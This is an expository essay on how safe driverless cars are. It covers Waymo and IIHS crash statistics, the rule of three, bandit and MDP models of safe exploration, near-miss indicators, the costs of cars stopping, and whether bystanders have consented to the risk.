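IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a separate analysis that also favours the cars. IIHS researchers took the crash reports that several companies had sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. They then judged from the damage and injuries whether an ordinary driver would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, they judged that 22% would have been reported, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Over about 50 million miles, the Waymo cars' rate of such crashes was 68% lower than the human rate in the same places.

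The judgement about reporting has a large effect on the result. If the researchers had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 36%. Results also vary by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it drove few miles. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses do not contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, but the safety advantage evidently depends on what is counted. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, close to Waymo's 82%. Its method was independent, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage.

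Differences in how people and companies report crashes mostly make Waymo look worse in comparisons with human drivers. People leave around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, while a company has strong reasons to report everything. Waymo corrects its benchmark for unreported injury crashes but not for unreported serious ones.

A stronger objection is that the benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles from recent model years. Even if careful drivers had half the average rate of serious crashes, the benchmark would fall to 29, and Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer.

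Some of Waymo's miles are driven with nobody aboard, so there is one fewer person who could be hurt. The company points out that airbags inflate in an empty car too, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated are also down by 82%. The cars can ask remote staff for advice in unusual situations, so the record is that of a learner with something like a mentor. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

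Serious crashes are so few that how each one is classified matters. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If two of these unknown cases were serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the US urban rate, human drivers would average fewer than three deaths over its 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 6% chance of the same record.

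### The rule of three

The ceiling of about $3/N$ used earlier for $N$ crash-free trips comes from a short calculation. If a road's crash chance per trip is $p$, the chance of $N$ trips without a crash is $(1-p)^N$. The highest crash chance that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

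This rule, which statisticians call the "rule of three", works for miles as well as trips. In Los Angeles, Waymo drove 67 million miles without a serious crash, which puts its rate below 0.045 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.15. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but that only puts its rate below 0.35. The human benchmark there is 0.22, so the record doesn't establish that Waymo's rate is lower, although its table shows a 100% reduction in both cities.

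Austin is a borderline case. The rule gives a ceiling of 0.14 per million miles, just below the benchmark of 0.17, but it tests only whether the rate is too high. Researchers usually quote an interval that leaves out 2.5% on either side, which replaces the rule's 3 with 3.7 and raises Austin's ceiling to about 0.175, just above the benchmark.

For the whole fleet, three crashes are enough to show a clear reduction compared with human drivers, if the benchmark is right. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, which is 85% to 99% fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

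The driverless fleet's records are nowhere near enough to compare streets. If the fleet had divided its miles equally among 10,000 streets, each would have about 27,000 miles, and at least 9,997 of them would have no serious crash. On a one-mile street, it would take over 14 million passes without a serious crash to show that the cars have a lower serious-crash rate than the average human driver. At 100 passes a day, that would take about 390 years. The 180 injury crashes are also too few, because they would leave more than 98% of the streets without one.

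### What pooling gains and what it hides

Waymo equates its fleet's mileage to more than 300 human driving lifetimes. At the benchmark rate, more than four in five people would drive for a lifetime without a serious crash, so most would have none to learn from. Waymo can get a usable estimate of the risk only because it pools all the fleet's miles into one record.

That estimate is an average over very different places. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, and the combined figure of 0.21 is not close to either. One dangerous street barely changes the average. If 999 streets have a rate of 0.2, one has a rate of 2 and all carry the same traffic, the pooled rate is 0.202. The fleet could keep an excellent overall record for decades while sending cars down the one street it should avoid.

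Waymo also pools the records of different versions of its software and hardware. Recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and the company notes that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part. But future versions of the software may be better or worse on a given street than the versions that produced the record.

A compromise is to let each street borrow from similar ones. Skaug and Nojoumian suggest this as an improvement to their own method, under the name empirical Bayes:

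$$r^{\text{EB}}_e=w\,r_e+(1-w)\,r^{\text{SPF}}_e.$$

Here $r_e$ is the street's own crash rate, $r^{\text{SPF}}_e$ is the rate expected from its features, such as its width and type, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the amount of data on the street. Suppose that similar streets average 0.2 serious crashes per million miles and that the designer gives this average as much weight as ten million miles of driving. A car then has a serious crash on a street where the fleet has driven only 100,000 miles. The street's own rate is now 10 per million miles, but the combined estimate rises only from 0.2 to about 0.3. This small increase is sensible because the crash may have been bad luck.

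But if the street's rate really is 10, this caution leaves the estimate at only 1.1 even after a million miles and ten serious crashes. Giving the average less weight would help a vehicle identify the bad street sooner, but would also make it avoid many good streets after one unlucky day. The right weight depends on how much similar streets differ, and measuring that takes a large crash record.

### How Waymo opens new roads

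Waymo adds whole cities and kinds of road in stages. In July 2026, it announced that it would soon start driving without a human specialist in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Only employees would ride at first, and the public later. Its new vehicle model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, was still driving with a specialist present. In Dallas, the service began in February with people from a waiting list and opened to everyone in August, after carrying nearly 150,000 riders. Waymo said then that it would soon test driverless cars on Dallas freeways, the last step before it offers freeway trips to the public.

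Driverless services expand in stages, much like an algorithm that starts with a set of safe arms and gradually adds to it. While new conditions are unfamiliar, each stage keeps a fallback, either a specialist at the wheel or the ordinary streets where the service already runs. Employees take the early rides, which spares public passengers the risk but doesn't protect people in other cars or on the pavement.

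In Britain, motorways have the lowest death rate per mile of any type of road, so an algorithm that relied on human crash records would probably open freeways first. In Dallas, Waymo is instead adding freeways after city streets. It has few driverless miles on freeways and leaves them out of its safety comparison, and a mistake at high speed may be much worse.

The evidence for opening a road also has to come from sources other than the early trips. Suppose each of the 150,000 Dallas riders travelled ten miles, for a total of 1.5 million. A fleet no safer than the average human driver would have about a 73% chance of covering that distance without a serious crash. By the rule of three, a crash-free record would only show that the serious crash rate was below two per million miles, ten times the human average, so the pessimistic algorithms would not have opened Dallas on that evidence.

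Waymo instead decides before release whether its software is safe enough, using a written safety case that combines simulation, hazard analysis and tests against set criteria. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A bandit can't be tested this way, because it can learn from a crash only by having one. The crash record after release then serves as a check on the safety case.

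Closing a road takes far less evidence than opening one. If a newly opened kind of road were as safe as the human average of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the chance of a serious crash within the first 100,000 miles would be about 2%. A crash that early is a good reason to stop and investigate. But an operator that watches many roads will get false alarms. With 50 new areas, all as safe as the average, there is a 65% chance that at least one has a serious crash in its first 100,000 miles.

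A regulator would need mileage to calculate a crash rate, but US companies only have to report crashes. Without mileage, a regulator can't tell whether a road has many crashes because it is dangerous or because it is busy. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a driverless car company, but could not calculate a crash rate from them. It concludes that the present reporting system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion of driverless fleets.

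## What the bandit model leaves out

A bandit model gives each road a single crash rate, as do the crash records in the last section. In the two-road example, the dangerous short road has a one in 1,000 chance of a crash regardless of the weather or how carefully the car takes the bends. This makes the model too pessimistic in some ways and too optimistic in others. A designer can correct each fault, but only with a model that needs more data, computing or outside knowledge.

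### Danger depends on how the car drives

A bandit car makes one decision a day and then waits for the result, while a real car can also slow down along the way. Suppose that all the danger on the short road comes from one blind bend, and that taking the bend slowly adds a minute and cuts the crash chance to one in 100,000. The short road would then take 21 minutes and be well within the limit of one in 10,000. A bandit with one arm per road has no option to take the bend slowly, so it would still give up a road that a real car could use within the limit.

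The designer could add "short road, slowly" as a third arm, but ten bends with two speeds each would make 1,024 arms. A Markov decision process (MDP) avoids this by describing the trip as a series of states, such as "approaching the bend at 50 miles an hour". In each state the car chooses an action, which leads to the next state with some probability. A bandit is an MDP with only one state. If $H(s)$ is the lowest possible chance of a crash between state $s$ and the end of the trip, then

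$$H(s)=\min_{a}\Bigl[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,H(s')\Bigr],$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ causes a crash at once, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that it brings the car unharmed to state $s'$. The calculation runs backwards from the destination, where $H$ is zero.

The second term matters because a harmless action can lead to a dangerous position. Pulling halfway across an intersection may carry no immediate risk, but if stopping there and driving on both carry a risk of one in 100, then so does pulling halfway across. The bandit model doesn't include such positions, so it underestimates the risk in such cases.

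Checking every possible sequence of actions would take far too long. If a car and one other road user each have four options at each of 100 steps, there are $16^{100}$ sequences, a number with 121 digits. Isele and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that each other vehicle keeps its present speed, within a margin of error that grows the further ahead they predict.

Their car is waiting to turn at a junction without signs or signals. It can wait or pull out at one of three accelerations. At every step, the program blocks any acceleration that would bring the car into an area where another vehicle might be. The car explores only the remaining options, which always include waiting.

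The car explored only in simulation, where it had no collisions in 20,000 training trials. By the rule of three, that puts the crash chance below 1.5 in 10,000 per turn. The simulated traffic followed a driving model that keeps safe distances, which made crashes less likely. The researchers afterwards checked the learned behaviour on a real vehicle at a T-junction in Mountain View, California.

The paper's guarantee is weaker than the result of zero collisions suggests. In its worked example, another vehicle strays from its predicted position with a random error of about 3 metres, and the car allows a margin of 15 metres. The formula caps the chance that the other vehicle leaves its predicted area at just under 1% if its driver also moves 8 metres away from danger, and at 9% if he moves 8 metres towards it. Lowering the cap to one in 10,000 would take a margin of about 200 metres, even if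 the driver moved away from danger. The true risk is probably much lower, but the proof can't show this because the formula assumes very little about the shape of the errors.

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, let the vehicle collect data in the middle of a trip. In one of their simulations, a car follows another without a usable model of how its own controls affect its motion. Its safety score is

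$$h = z - 1.8\,v,$$

where $z$ is the gap in metres and $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. The score stays above zero as long as the gap is longer than 1.8 seconds of travel.

A safety filter checks each command before the car carries it out. The filter lets a command through if even a pessimistic estimate shows that it won't use up the gap too quickly. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest command that passes. At first the car knows so little that no command passes. Most methods would then hand over to a backup controller, but this one gives the command that would improve the score most on an optimistic estimate, measures what happens and updates its model.

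That is the UCB rule with safety in place of reward. UCB was dangerous on the short road, but here every measurement shows how the gap is changing, so the car can learn long before it gets too close. The car explored often during the first six seconds and kept a safe gap throughout the 100-second run.

But this run took 100,000 measurements a second. At low sampling rates the method sometimes failed, though less often than random commands did. The theorem as printed requires a long interval between measurements, but the explanation and the experiments show that a short one is safer. The guarantee also assumes that some safe command always exists and that the designer knows how fast the situation can change. Capone and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real vehicle.

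Other methods limit average risk instead of blocking individual actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020), three simulated cars learned to cross an intersection while their measured risk stayed around a set limit, which is less strict than staying below that limit. Richer models can also be too slow. *Safe Deep Q-Network for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2021) describes an earlier method that steers a car safely among pedestrians, but its computing time grows too steeply with the number of road users for a car to use it in real time.

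### Ice, roadworks and new software

The standard bandit also assumes that each road's crash chance is the same every day. Suppose the short road's crash chance is one in a million on dry mornings and one in 1,000 on icy ones. A contextual bandit receives a description of the conditions, called the context, before it chooses a road. The table compares it with a standard bandit when both are given the crash rates in advance and apply a limit of one in 10,000.

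| Icy mornings in a working year of 250 days | Average crash chance on the short road | Plain bandit | Contextual bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 in 10,000 | Takes the short road every day, including ten days at ten times the limit | Takes it on the 240 dry days |
| 40 | 1.6 in 10,000 | Never takes it | Takes it on the 210 dry days |

The plain model overestimates a route's safety when bad days are rare, and underestimates it when they are common enough to push the average over the limit.

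The drawback of the contextual model is that it needs separate evidence for each condition. Showing that a road is within the limit takes about 30,000 crash-free trips. With ten icy mornings a year, one car would need 3,000 years to show this for ice. Four kinds of weather, three times of day, and roadworks or no roadworks make 24 contexts, or 720,000 trips in total. The car could share evidence between similar contexts, but then the designer has to specify how similar they are.

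Weather affects the car's sensors as well as the road surface. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) review roadside sensors in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and report that lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, loses range in heavy rain, fog and snow. Lidar on a car has the same problem, so its range may be shortest when the road is most dangerous.

A context helps only with changes the car can detect before it leaves. For changes without warning, researchers use bandits that gradually forget old results. Suppose the short road has had 30,000 crash-free trips when roadworks raise its crash chance to one in 1,000. A learner that uses the plain average would make about 3,300 more trips there, with about three crashes, before the average passed the limit. A learner that counted only the last 250 trips would react to the first crash. But it could never show that any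 road was within the limit, because by the rule of three, 250 crash-free trips can only show that the crash chance is below 1.2%.

New software raises the same problem on every road at once. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that software changes can require new evidence of safety. If a hundred cars each used the short road once every working day, they would need 300 working days to make 30,000 trips. A company that updated its software every three months and discarded the old record each time would never accumulate 30,000 trips on one version.

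Operators already face conditions that their software handles badly. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, mentions a Waymo recall connected with a flooded road and a pause in highway rides for a software update on construction zones. Both problems came from temporary conditions, which would not show up in a road's average crash rate.

### What hard braking can tell a car

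A bandit that records only crashes learns nothing from near misses, such as a car stopping a metre short of a truck. If near misses indicate where crashes will happen, the model overestimates how long learning must take.

Warning signs such as hard braking are common. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) collected 3.4 million cases of harsh braking or acceleration on 24,673 street segments in Milan over six weeks, or about 138 per segment. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia, using data from cars connected to Google's Android Auto. California's local roads had about three hard brakings per 100 miles and 7.5 crashes per million miles, or roughly 4,000 hard brakings for every crash. At that braking rate, a car that drives ten miles on local roads every working day would brake hard about 75 times a year.

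Road segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both Virginia and California, but the link was much stronger in Virginia. After adjusting for road type and other features, Li and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If their model uses natural logarithms, a segment with ten times as much hard braking would have about 70% more crashes in Virginia and 5% more in California. In California, a ramp on the segment made far more difference than hard braking, multiplying the crash rate by about three and a half.

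The braking data also came from a recent month and the crash data from earlier years, so the comparison can capture only lasting features of a road. Hard braking depends on the driver. A driverless car that brakes early for everything would produce a different record from a human driver on the same street, so the designer would have to measure the link between hard braking and crashes again.

More precise measures use distance and speed. Time-to-collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept the same speed and direction. Salah and colleagues conclude that no single near-miss measure works for every kind of conflict. For example, simple time-to-collision works when one car is following another, but crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. Another common measure, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next one reaching it, can be calculated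 only after the danger has passed.

Statisticians can use extreme value theory to forecast crashes from near misses. They fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to a time-to-collision of zero, where the vehicles touch. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tries this with simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds. It simulates five hours of traffic at each intersection with each of two models, a rule-based one and a machine learning one trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic.

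The rule-based model gave no usable forecasts. The table shows the learned model's results, in crashes per year, for four of the five intersections.

| Intersection | Crashes reported to police | Forecast from near misses, runs analysed separately | Forecast from near misses, runs combined | Projection from simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
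| d | 2.67 | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

When the researchers analysed the runs separately, all five forecasts fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the true crash rates. But the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every intersection would also have fallen within all five. A guess of one a year would have had a slightly smaller average error than either set of forecasts. The forecasts also depend heavily on how the runs are analysed. At intersection b, the same near misses gave a forecast of 1.79 crashes a year with the runs analysed separately and 0.01 with the runs combined.

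The simulated crashes were a much worse guide, partly because the simulation was so short that one crash in five hours projects to 1,752 a year. But that doesn't explain intersection d, where the model produced about 27 crashes in five hours. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes, so the model had learned how people avoid collisions but not how they cause them.

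*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies a related fault in simulators that create dangerous situations for testing. Real drivers usually notice the danger and brake or swerve, but many simulations leave out these reactions and produce unrealistically aggressive collisions. A test car may then fail in situations that would rarely occur on real roads.

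A simulator can also be gentler than reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because the simulator doesn't expose failures that happen on the road. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the difference between simulation and reality in tests of automated driving, only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measure: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A simulator that produces realistic camera images may therefore still predict crashes incorrectly.

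A designer could use warning signs by having the car record near misses as well as crashes on each trip, and adding a formula that links the two. The car would then learn much faster, but the accuracy of what it learned would depend on the formula. Checking the formula requires data on real crashes, which are scarce. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) estimated crash risk from Waymo's sensor data, but it had no reliable record of crashes in the area, so it could check its model only against other near misses.

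So a sudden rise in hard braking is a good reason to slow down or investigate a road, but it is harder to justify using hard-braking data to open one. If the short road had ten times the usual amount of hard braking, even the stronger Virginia estimate would predict only 70% more crashes, and the car could not determine from that whether it was on a road a thousand times as dangerous as the other.

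### The cost of refusing to drive

In many of the safe bandit models, the fallback harms nobody and is always available. A car that refuses a trip before leaving home comes fairly close to this, but its passenger still has to get to work. Waymo's comparison counts 3 serious crashes for its cars against an expected 58 for human drivers. By that measure, a passenger who drives himself instead faces about 19 times the risk. Refusing the trip makes him safer only if the day's conditions raise the car's risk more than 19 times as much as they raise his risk when driving himself.

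Stopping during a trip can be more dangerous than continuing. Suppose a car sees an object it doesn't recognize. Driving slowly past has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious crash, while stopping in a fast lane has a one-in-5,000 chance, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. A rule that treats stopping as safe and blocks every other action with a risk above one in 20,000 would make the car stop, doubling the chance of a serious crash.

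Even a harmless stop can hold up other people. In *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, a woman spent 50 minutes behind two Waymo cars at an intersection before she called the police. In *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, Trock (2026) describes Waymo cars that ran out of power in holiday traffic and blocked the road for hours. Cars that run the same software and meet the same conditions may all stop together, which would be more disruptive than a single stopped car.

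A blocked road can also lead to deaths without a crash. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that the American regulator is pressing developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency services. *Waymo* (Blasting News, 2026) reports that police or firefighters had to move stuck Waymo cars at least six times within a few months. In one case, a car could not get past slowed traffic near a roadside fire even with remote help, and a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park about half an hour after the call.

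A car that asks a mentor for help instead of stopping is only about as safe as the mentor. The same article reports that a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car to continue past a school bus with its warning lights flashing.

A model that assumes stopping carries no risk overstates how safe caution is. In an MDP, the designer can make stopping an ordinary action whose risk depends on where the car is, so the model can treat stopping in a motorway lane differently from stopping on a quiet side street. These risks are hard to estimate because crash records leave out some harms, such as the harm to a patient when a stopped car delays an ambulance.

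Training can also make a car too cautious. When Isele and colleagues trained their car to keep its distance from traffic, it more often failed to complete its turn within the 20 seconds allowed. They could reduce these failures by raising the penalty for running out of time, but the designer has to decide how much longer the car should wait to keep a few extra metres from traffic.

### Harm to people who never agreed to the experiment

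The bandit model has one learner, which receives both the rewards and the harm. On the short road, however, the passenger saves ten minutes while a cyclist shares the risk and saves no time. The model makes such trips look more acceptable than they are, because the passenger can seem to have accepted the danger for everyone.

Raji and Dobbe criticize public-road testing in general because companies endanger pedestrians and other drivers to collect data for their own products. They argue that the vehicles in the Uber and Tesla deaths were in effect undergoing public beta-testing, so failures were to be expected and companies needed adequate protection in place beforehand. A small group of developers and entrepreneurs makes the decisions about such testing, and Raji and Dobbe want affected communities to have a meaningful way to object.

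A comparison with medicine strengthens the argument. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 post on Schneier on Security, quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who argues that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Patients in a trial have also agreed to take part and can leave, whereas a pedestrian can opt out only by staying off the street and may not know that a passing car is learning.

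The opposing case is that waiting also kills people. The post quotes a neurosurgeon who calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and notes that more than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in one year. Doctors also end trials early when a treatment works so well that withholding it from the control group would be wrong. If driverless cars could do a tenth of American driving and halve the death rate on those miles, a year's delay would result in nearly 2,000 more deaths, among people who didn't agree to the delay either.

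Companies also cannot simply wait for proof of reliability. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper quoted in the same post, calculates that vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. It concludes that this might take fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years, so a rule that required such proof before release would amount to a ban.

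Several readers of the post pointed out that the drug comparison is weaker than it first appears. Deaths in a trial show that a drug is bad only if more people die with it than without it. But the case against delay also depends on a comparison, and Waymo's record does not yet settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The evidence on serious crashes is stronger, but it supports careful expansion more than it supports any particular estimate of lives lost to delay.

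A good overall record also doesn't justify every experiment. The argument about delay concerns whether driverless cars should replace human drivers, while the car in the two-road example already has a safe way to work and would take the short road only to save ten minutes. A company that defended a trip on the short road by the lives it might save would have to show that what the car learned would prevent more harm elsewhere, and that the company couldn't learn the same thing from crash records or on a closed track.

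On the other hand, strictly requiring consent would rule out far more than robot cars. Human learners practise on public roads without asking each pedestrian, and society accepts this under conditions such as licences, instructors and insurance. A fleet operator could face comparable conditions, but it makes the same choice in many cars at once, which gives the public a stronger claim to a say in that choice.

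A designer can represent part of this by setting a separate risk limit for each group. Suppose one route has a crash risk of three in a million for the passenger and one in a million for people outside the car, while another has one in a million for the passenger and two in a million for people outside it. The second route has the lower total risk, at three in a million compared with four. But if the limit for people outside the car is 1.5 in a million, only the first route is allowed.

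Separate limits require separate injury records for each group on each street, which divides already scarce data further. If the limits are strict enough, there may be no route that meets all of them. Separate limits also leave open who chooses the figure of 1.5. If the company chooses it alone, the cyclist on the short road has a limit meant to protect her but still has no way to refuse the risk.
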